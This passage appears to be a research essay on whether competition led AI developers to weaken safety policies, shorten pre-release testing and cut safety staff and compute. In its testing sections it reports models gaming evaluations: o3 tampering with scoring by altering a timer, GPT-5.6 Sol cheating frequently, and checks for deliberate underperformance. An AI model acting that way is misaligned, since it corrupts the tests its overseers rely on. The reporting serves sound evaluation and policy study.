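Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have led regulators to step in. If Anthropic instead admits in a report that the risk is too high but defends the release anyway, it probably won't face the same reaction. A pause could also have convinced other people that the danger was serious, which might have helped solve the collective action problem.

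They also worried that eleven other companies with similar frameworks, many of them modeled on Anthropic's, could use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic at least added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which its imitators might skip. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

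Their most interesting objection is that if Anthropic is right that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to competitors, it should be pushing much harder for regulation that slows everyone down. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap includes plans for a policy framework on how quickly AI development should proceed.

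Williams and Freund nonetheless became more positive after studying the details. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that its model added little risk even if that was false. Or it could openly drop the promise and explain why, which they considered the best option. They had never thought a pause was likely.

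They also pointed out that Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard it was already using. The rewrite changed what Anthropic had promised to do about more dangerous future models, so it is evidence about the company's expectations and doesn't show that safety investment fell in February 2026.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust" its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

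This clause depends on a rival's conduct, regardless of OpenAI's own position. One reckless release by a company far behind OpenAI could trigger it, but a release with good safeguards by a company slightly ahead could not. The clause is closer to the copying that Fernández Domingos and Han found in their experiment than to the idea that companies cut corners when they fall behind. It also gives little support to the version of that idea in which new entrants cause the corner-cutting, because a new competitor would trigger the clause only by releasing a dangerous model with poor safeguards.

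The conditions limit how far OpenAI can loosen its safeguards, but the last one, which requires it to stay more protective than the other developer, is a weak limit if that developer has almost no safeguards. OpenAI could then remove many of its own and still comply. The condition about overall risk would be the main limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. OpenAI could reason that a dangerous capability is already available to anyone who wants it, so its own model adds little risk.

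The clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so its use should be easy to spot. OpenAI announced no adjustment in July 2025, when it first treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as having High capability in biology, and it turned on the extra safeguards. Unless OpenAI announces an adjustment, the clause is evidence that it wanted the option to lower a safeguard, not that it has done so.

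### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This reservation gave Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's clause gave OpenAI, because it had no comparable list of conditions. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single AI company can slow down without help from regulators.

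Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 took competitors into account less obviously. Its most serious risk category was for models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Taken literally, this excludes a model that helps an attacker no more than other available tools do. A rival's release could therefore reduce Meta's obligations without Meta having to change its policy or announce anything. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out this kind of comparison with other companies' models.

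A rule like Meta's is most useful to a company that trails the frontier, because another developer will usually have released a similarly capable model first. Such a rule would produce the pattern that the rank version predicts even if the follower felt no pressure to hurry. A reasonable argument for the rule is that withholding a dangerous capability may protect very few people if it is already freely available. But when several companies reason this way, each can treat the others' models as the existing risk, and none has to take responsibility for the total risk.

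### Is competition the real reason?

These policies are fairly strong evidence that companies *expect* competition to affect their safety decisions. Anthropic is unusually direct about this, saying it publishes its safety goals partly to force through work that is otherwise hard to prioritize because it can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

The policies are weak evidence of what companies spend on safety. The closest thing to a budget is Anthropic's estimate, in its 2024 policy, that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees, counting security and related work. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its new safety goals. Without such figures, a company could weaken its promises while hiring more safety researchers, or move those researchers to other work without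 breaking any promise.

A more cynical explanation is that competition is an excuse. Perhaps Anthropic made a promise when it was easy to keep, dropped it when it became burdensome, and blamed its rivals because that sounded better than admitting the burden.

The timing gives this explanation some support. Anthropic made its strictest promise in 2023, when Claude 2 was well behind GPT-4, and dropped it in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was practically level with GPT-5.3 Codex. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies promised less when they were further behind. The burden of keeping the promise fits the timing better. Claude 2 needed only basic safeguards, many of which Anthropic had already committed to, so a pause was a remote possibility.

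Two weeks before releasing version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old policy's lower threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the promise to make a case that the resulting risks were acceptable. This is somewhat suspicious, but dropping the promise spared Anthropic little work, because it was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, which covered some of the same risks. The much more demanding requirements were at higher levels.

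Timing can't settle the question, because a pause may also hurt a company more in a close race than when it is a distant third and has less of a lead to lose.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite have little to do with rivals. Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for AI models was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

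The technical problem makes the promise hard to keep, and competition makes it harder to stop and solve the problem. A company with no competitors could wait until it was able to keep the promise. The cynical explanation and Anthropic's explanation could therefore both be partly true, and it isn't possible to tell from the policies how much each contributed.

Companies might also soften their safety language in order to compete. OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission statement in a 2024 tax document. According to Coinlive's paraphrase, Edward Geist, a senior policy researcher at RAND, thinks companies change their language to show investors and policymakers that safety concerns won't make them back down in economic competition. If so, a company could change its wording to attract money or political support without changing its safety work.

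Anthropic's appendix provides a better test of whether competition was the main reason the company dropped its original promise, because it commits Anthropic to being stricter if the competitive pressure goes away. If Anthropic gains a clear lead with a highly capable model, or all its competitors adopt strong safeguards, it should accept the delays it has promised. If it finds a new reason not to, competition was probably not the main reason.

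## Pre-release safety testing at OpenAI

The time OpenAI has allowed for testing its models before release is the best-documented record of what a company did, rather than what it intended to do under its policies. OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4, and two years later it gave some of them less than a week with o3. This comparison seems to support the claim strongly, since OpenAI had much closer rivals in 2025 than in early 2023, but it leaves out the models in between, and OpenAI lost and regained the lead more than once in those years.

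### The long waits of 2019 and 2023

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and released only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

OpenAI mostly spent those months watching how people used the smaller versions, so the staged release of GPT-2 differed from the testing periods before later releases. OpenAI also had no product that depended on the model, so it lost little by waiting. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how the company would behave once it could lose customers by delaying a release.

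OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, and the episode later became a standard example of excessive caution. thezvi instead argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it shows that if a technology is improving exponentially, people who refuse to respond "too early" will respond too late.

GPT-4's testing was closer to modern pre-release testing. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before the launch. (Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research for this list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it.) People familiar with the tests later told the Financial Times that testers had six months. One tester said it took two months to discover some of the model's dangerous capabilities.

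OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the middle of this period. The product quickly became popular, but OpenAI held back a much better model for more than three months after the launch. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of the company delaying a release while it was ahead, although testing may not have been the only reason for the delay.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework's new protocol for catastrophic-risk tests. In July, three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. According to the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, testers compressed the tests into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

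A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that it was "not the best way to do it". His team had spent the previous few weeks on practice runs and had evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders had also agreed that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

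Other tests of GPT-4o lasted much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, working from early March to late June, with about ten weeks of that before the launch. But their work centered on the model's speech features, and in May OpenAI held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The catastrophic-risk tests mainly covered text and images. Both "one week" and "ten weeks" are therefore accurate for GPT-4o, depending on which tests we count. OpenAI published the card 87 days after the launch.

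The employees quoted by the Post complained about a fixed launch date, which a company might set for many reasons, and none of them blamed a particular competitor. This was also OpenAI's first major launch under the protocol, so the week of testing doesn't establish that OpenAI had shortened the protocol.

### The Financial Times report on o3

In April 2025, a few days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. Some of o3's testers were getting less than a week. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wasn't putting enough time and resources into finding and reducing risks. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article, by Cristina Criddle.

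The people familiar with the matter blamed "competitive pressures", and OpenAI was racing Meta, Google and xAI, among others, according to the article. One person testing o3 gave a slightly different reason, that OpenAI wanted to release the technology faster because demand for it had grown. If growing demand is the cause, OpenAI would hurry even with a comfortable lead over its competitors, because each week of delay would cost it more revenue than before.

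Several outlets repeated the Financial Times story without adding independent sources, for example in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, also mentions competition from DeepSeek. Goldbach's copy of the original doesn't mention DeepSeek, so the story is poor evidence that competition from DeepSeek shortened OpenAI's tests.

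OpenAI replied that its testing took less time because it had made the process more efficient, partly by automating it. It said it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's reply could explain a shorter testing period, but it doesn't fully answer the eight people, who also complained about thoroughness and resources. Neither side gave figures for hours of work or computing power, and the article doesn't report how many of the eight made each complaint.

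### Untested versions

Two of the report's other complaints are easier to check. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models (giving them extra training) on specialist data, such as virology, and testing how much they could then help someone who wanted to misuse them. This is expensive because it takes outside experts, new datasets, engineers and computing power. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model, and had never published such results for o1 or o3-mini.

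The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points to the same gap in the safety report for o3-mini. In that report, OpenAI mentions that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a biological task but gives no result for a newer model. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for such tests and that its methods were the best it could use. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said that skipping them could lead AI companies to underestimate their models' worst risks. The gap is arguably more useful evidence about safety investment than the number of days, because automation doesn't explain why OpenAI would leave its newest models out of an expensive test.

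The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved before it was finished, and then kept improving the model. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions tested. The company told the Financial Times that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

This problem and the short testing windows are hard to fix together because the finished model exists only shortly before launch. Testers can have a long time with an unfinished version or a short time with the final one, unless the company delays the launch.

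### What METR had time to find

The o3 system card (OpenAI, 2025), dated 16 April, allows a partial check on the newspaper's account. OpenAI wrote that METR's evaluation of earlier checkpoints "spanned 15 days", while METR, according to miclchen, wrote of "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. Either way, METR had longer than the testers who got less than a week. OpenAI also gave outside groups the final launch candidates.

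Two or three weeks was enough for METR to find a worrying behavior in o3. METR asked the model to make a computer operation run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts caught it tampering with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer. However, METR thought that testing a model's capabilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", The Decoder reported.

### GPT-4.1 without a system card

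On 14 April 2025, two days before it released o3, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and wouldn't get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). No law required one, but before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. OpenAI also said GPT-4.1 did better than some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, argued that these improvements made a safety report more important.

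OpenAI may still have tested a model that it released without a system card. When it later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported several of the model's safety scores. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 out of 1 at resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark on which o3 had scored 0.97. This gap might have mattered to developers choosing a model in April, before the scores were reported.

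TechCrunch also lists two earlier problems. In December 2024, OpenAI published a safety report with benchmark results from a different version of the model than the one it released. It then launched deep research, a model for long research tasks, weeks before publishing the model's system card. OpenAI led Epoch's index both times, so its reporting had become less reliable before Google overtook it in March 2025.

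### Testing times since GPT-4

miclchen collected other published testing times. Most are for a single outside group, so they measure only part of the testing each model received.

| Model | Release | Testing time | Lead on Epoch's index during the tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | No reliable scores yet | Goldbach |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for catastrophic risks; about ten weeks for outside red teamers | OpenAI had lost it to Anthropic in February | Sun Journal; OpenAI |
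| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) | Anthropic | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) | OpenAI | miclchen |
| o3 | April 2025 | Under a week for some; 15 days or three weeks (METR) | Google DeepMind from 25 March | Goldbach; OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks (METR) | OpenAI | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks (METR) | OpenAI | miclchen |
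| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio, which tests for biological risks) | OpenAI | miclchen |

Testing times fell sharply after GPT-4, but they didn't keep falling. The time METR had for testing grew from six days with o1-preview to three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. Even three weeks is less than the minimum of 20 working days that the EU's code of practice for AI developers describes as appropriate for most such tests. METR first received a version of GPT-5 20 working days before its release, but it isn't clear that METR had access the whole time.

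The list has no figure for the full version of o1, which gave OpenAI one of its few large leads in December 2024. The American and British government testing institutes both examined o1 before release, but they described their findings as preliminary and their assessment as partial (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The number of days also became a worse measure of testing, because OpenAI gave outside testers more information. For GPT-5, METR checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR called this evaluation "a big step forward" in its *Progress Report* (2025).

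In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company. METR didn't disclose how long it had for the testing. The main difficulty was how often the model cheated. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. More time might have helped METR repair its tasks, but more testing on the same tasks wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

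As a condition of access, METR also had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its report, although METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and hadn't changed its conclusions. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

Some of the most useful testing may now happen while OpenAI's own staff use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing pre-release tests hadn't captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Weeks of internal use like this don't count towards an outside group's testing window, even if they reveal more than the outside tests do.

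### Shorter windows can mean more testing

Suppose a company releases one model in a year and has 10 people test it full time for 26 weeks, a total of 260 person-weeks. Two years later it releases eight models in a year, and 20 people test each one full time for two weeks. Each model gets 40 person-weeks of testing, and the yearly total is 320. The testing window for each model is 92% shorter, but the company does 23% more testing over the year.

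Each model gets 85% less human testing than before. Automated tests could make up the difference only if they let each tester do 6.5 times as much. If OpenAI also grew from 500 employees to 2,000, testing fell from 1% of its staff time to about 0.3%.

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did move in this direction. It released at least five of the models discussed here in 2025. To test each one for six months, it would have had to test several at once or release far fewer.

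Less testing per model is easier to defend if each model is only a small step beyond the last. GPT-4 was a new generation, while many later models were closer to updates. OpenAI presented the main GPT-5 models as successors to GPT-4o and o3, and found no significant increase in safety risk from GPT-4.5. Testers can reuse much of their earlier work when they test models like these, and some of these models may not need the EU code's full 20 days.

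This defense is weakest for o3, the model at the center of the Financial Times report. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it scored between 75.7% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Willison noted at the time that the o1 models had scored at most 32%. METR found that o3 was more capable than METR had projected from earlier trends. OpenAI's staff had four months between the preview and the release, so they may have tested versions of o3 for much longer than outsiders did. But a short outside test seems poorly suited to a model that is more capable than testers expected.

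Some problems also take time to find however many people are looking. The tester didn't say whether it took two months to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities because testers had to learn how to use the model or because they were working through a long list of possible dangers. Doubling the number of testers would have helped in the second case, but not much in the first.

### Did the tests shrink because OpenAI lost its lead?

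The events of April 2025 fit the claim best. Google DeepMind took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. Within about three weeks, OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to test o3, released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and added to its framework the clause about adjusting its safeguards. On 4 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "change of plans" under which the company would release o3 after all, probably within a couple of weeks (Willison, 2025). It did so 12 days later and regained the lead.

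The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. If METR finished its three weeks of work on o3 by the launch, it must have started by 26 March, the day after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. OpenAI had probably arranged those tests before it knew how good Gemini was. Competition could still have reduced the time given to later testers, but METR had even less time in February, when it got seven days with GPT-4.5 while OpenAI was in the lead.

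The GPT-4o tests also fit the claim, because OpenAI launched that model about ten weeks after losing its first lead to Anthropic. To know whether losing the lead caused the rushed testing, we would need testing times for the models OpenAI released during the year GPT-4 led, which miclchen's list doesn't include.

One former employee's account suggests the rushing started earlier. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, later described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates, according to the Sun Journal. GPT-4 led Epoch's index until February 29, so he was almost certainly describing a period when OpenAI was still ahead. He didn't say how long any test lasted.

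OpenAI didn't return to long tests when it regained the lead either. It led for most of the period from September 2024 to June 2026, and no outside group in the list had more than about three weeks with any of its models. Most of these leads were too small to count as comfortable, so the own-lead version of the claim doesn't clearly predict longer tests. GPT-5.5 is more informative because GPT-5.5 Pro did have a comfortable lead. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. That is one group's schedule, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if a leader used its advantage to test for longer.

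The shorter testing times may have more to do with the industry as a whole than with OpenAI's position in it. In February 2025, METR spent seven days on GPT-4.5 and about a week on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to miclchen. The testing times were almost the same even though OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic at the time.

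## Safety effort at OpenAI and Anthropic as their positions changed

OpenAI and Anthropic differed much more in the people and computing power they gave to safety than in the time they gave METR. Their competitive positions also moved in opposite directions, which makes them useful to compare.

All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, often from senior posts, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. They left in 2020 and 2021, soon after GPT-3 had apparently put OpenAI ahead of other laboratories. OpenAI therefore lost some of its most safety-minded people while it was probably leading. Because they chose to leave, their departures don't mean that OpenAI had cut its safety budget.

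Part of the disagreement was older and concerned OpenAI's charter, which promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, made keeping this promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation. The immediate pressure came from an investor, but competition probably played an indirect part, because OpenAI wanted the money partly to keep up with much richer laboratories such as Google's.

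### The promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, four months after launching GPT-4, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the next four years.

The promise roughly fits the claim that a developer invests more in safety when it is ahead. GPT-4 was then far ahead of competing models, and OpenAI offered safety researchers a large share of its compute, which was its scarcest resource.

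OpenAI apparently never gave the team the computing power it had promised, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. According to Quartz's summary of the story, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation, gives a figure of 1–2%. Kahn relied on unnamed people who knew the team's work. The New Yorker's figure is consistent with Kahn's report, though Kahn and the New Yorker may have talked to some of the same people.

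The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI tied it to the computing power it had in July 2023. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of that capacity and its total capacity then doubled every year, the team's share would fall to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. A share of 1–2% might therefore have been close to what OpenAI had promised by 2027, but it was far too little for the team's first year.

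OpenAI still had three years to catch up when it dissolved the team in May 2024. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, in the same week that GPT-4o launched.

GPT-4 led for about eight of the ten months that OpenAI's Superalignment team existed. If a comfortable lead were enough to free chips for safety research, the team should have had them by the end of 2023, but it did not. OpenAI dissolved the team about eleven weeks after losing the lead to Claude 3 Opus, which by itself looks like a company cutting safety after falling behind.

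OpenAI's lead may not have been enough to protect its safety effort, partly because a market leader needs a lot of chips to serve its customers. ChatGPT's popularity gave OpenAI a profitable use for every GPU it didn't give to researchers. In the race models, a lead supports safety because it lets the leader go more slowly. But a leader doesn't necessarily have spare computing power, and success with customers can make the shortage worse.

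### Counting OpenAI's safety staff

In Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that about 16 of them remained by August 2024. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's total staff grew from 375 to 770 during 2023, according to The Information, so 30 people would have been just under 4% of the company. The remaining 16 would have been about 2% of that total, but OpenAI kept growing, so their actual share was lower.

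These percentages probably exaggerate the fall in safety staff. Kokotajlo followed one group of people, didn't say how many replacements OpenAI had hired, and left out the staff who worked on the safety of current models. Many prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, thought that AGI was decades away and that worries about it were overhyped. A manager who agreed with them could move people from AGI safety to product safety without thinking the company was doing less for safety. However, Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers also invented some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models, so losing them could affect current products too.

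OpenAI continued to reorganize after it dissolved the Superalignment team:

- In May 2024 it created a committee to advise on safety and security decisions across the company.
- In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. The team's leader was Miles Brundage, who had written the 2019 paper on responsible development with Askell and Hadfield.
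- At the end of 2025 it advertised for a new head of preparedness, to oversee its work on catastrophic risks.
- In early 2026 it reportedly closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the few members elsewhere. That team mostly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, so closing it probably removed little technical safety work.

Kokotajlo said some members of the Superalignment team moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. A count of safety staff based on team names would miss them. Outsiders could also reasonably count an engineer who spends half of each week training a model to refuse dangerous requests as one safety employee, half of one, or none.

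The companies could solve this by publishing their own figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked several of them how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research, counting each person once. xAI reported four people. OpenAI answered that it had "multiple teams" and gave no number.

Outsiders' estimates of OpenAI's safety staff vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts its technical safety staff at 15. In March 2026, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gave a rough estimate for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she put their full-time safety staff at about 373, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI.

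OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its safety staff thirteenfold in about a year. The 2025 estimate probably covers a few research teams, while Olson included many other safety jobs. Comparing counts with such different scopes would show a huge increase in this case, or a collapse if the broader count came first.

Even if safety staff all keep doing the same work, spreading them across a company makes it harder for them to track the resources that safety receives. The Superalignment team could compare the chips it received with the chips OpenAI had promised, but researchers in a dozen product groups have no shared budget to check. They also report to managers who have launch dates to meet.

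### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a first version of Claude by spring 2022, months before ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. When the company began offering Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. At first, only users Anthropic approved could use it, according to Vox. The general public got access with Claude 2 on 11 July 2023.

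Anthropic says it held Claude back when the model was well ahead of what the public could use, and released it after other companies had caught up. The own-lead version of the hypothesis, in which a developer takes more care when it is ahead, predicts this. A ranking of public models would have missed Anthropic's lead, so the delay is easy to mistake for a follower's caution.

But Anthropic may not have given up much by waiting. It had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to The Information, and running a popular chatbot takes engineers, support staff and many chips. Nobody knew yet how much demand there would be. A small company in that position might have delayed a launch even without safety concerns.

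### Anthropic's safety work while it trailed

Anthropic was behind OpenAI on Epoch's index from Claude's release until the end of 2025, except for about six months in 2024. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40 and OpenAI's at 15. Because Anthropic was the smaller company, the gap would have been even larger as a share of total staff.

Olson's estimate suggests a different order. If OpenAI had about 200 of the 373 people, the other three companies had about 173 between them, so Anthropic had fewer than OpenAI. Anthropic could still have had a larger share of its staff on safety, but checking that would require a separate figure for the company. When Anthropic answered the same question in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), it didn't give a number, but listed teams for alignment science, interpretability (the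 study of what happens inside a model), red teaming and safeguards, "and more".

Better evidence comes from May 2025, when Anthropic released the Claude 4 models. Contrary Research notes that these were the first models to require Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. OpenAI's o3 was leading the index at the time, so Anthropic turned on its most expensive safeguards while it was behind.

One of these safeguards is a set of classifiers, extra AI models that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers. In Anthropic's early tests, classifiers of this kind cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, as eido-askayo (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*. But they also used a meaningful amount of extra computing power and blocked some harmless requests. A trailing company has good reason to avoid both problems, since it could use that computing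 power to serve more customers, and customers whose requests are blocked can switch to a rival.

Anthropic's decision to turn on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 counts against the idea that followers always skimp on safety. It doesn't show that Anthropic was more careful than the leader, because OpenAI turned on similar biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent only two months later. Anthropic had also committed to ASL-3 in its scaling policy long before it knew how close the race would be, and skipping the safeguards would have meant openly breaking its best-known promise.

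### Safety figures in Anthropic's prospectus

By June 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). If the own-lead version is right, Anthropic's safety investment should have grown with its lead. The company was about to describe its finances in a share prospectus, which could have shown whether that had happened.

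Anthropic's draft prospectus doesn't say how much the company has spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic wrote that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investment are unclear. It also wrote that it needs continuous, overlapping model releases to stay competitive.

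The prospectus describes the same conflict that Askell and her co-authors described in 2019. Companies can face lawsuits if a prospectus misleads investors, so they have reason to take its wording seriously, but for the same reason their lawyers list every risk they can think of. The statement that safety competes for resources is therefore good evidence that the conflict exists, but poor evidence of how often companies favor other priorities over safety.

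Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. He also argues that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a company can present itself as more careful to the public than to its investors, and neither description reliably shows how much it spends on safety.

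Anthropic published the closest thing to a safety budget in a September 2026 blog post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development in one week of July. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, this estimate is conservative because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on people, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains.

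News reports disagree about what a second figure in the post, about 12%, measures. Soni and Business Today both wrote that it was safety's share of the research that AI carried out itself. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took it to be the share of all research computing power that went to AI-run research, which would not measure safety work. The 6% figure is safer to use.

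Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated from the prospectus that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing power for safety in those six months, not counting salaries. The real amount could be quite different, because the 6% covers one week in July, which may not represent the previous half-year, and the two sources may not include the same kinds of work.

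Anthropic's 6% is hard to compare with the 1–2% that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received. The 6% covers all of Anthropic's safety research, while the OpenAI figure covers a single team two or three years earlier. The two percentages may also be shares of different totals.

The more serious problem is that Anthropic has published no figure from the years when it was behind, so nobody can tell whether 6% was a rise or a fall. Anthropic did write that it would expect its measurements to change if AI companies coordinated to slow down. This suggests that it thinks its use of computing power depends partly on its rivals, but it didn't say that safety's share would rise.

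### Why would a follower invest so much?

If the rank version of the claim is right, OpenAI should have done more for safety than Anthropic in most of the years up to 2025. But Anthropic did at least as much, judging by the narrower headcount and the date of the first expensive safeguards. OpenAI's early losses of safety staff count against the own-lead version, because they began while OpenAI was ahead. People who accept the claim could reply in several ways.

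The simplest explanation for Anthropic's safety effort is that its founders care unusually strongly about safety and hired people who agree with them. They started the company for this reason, so it would be surprising if its market position mattered more than their views. Those views would then be a confounder, hiding the effect of competition when researchers compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

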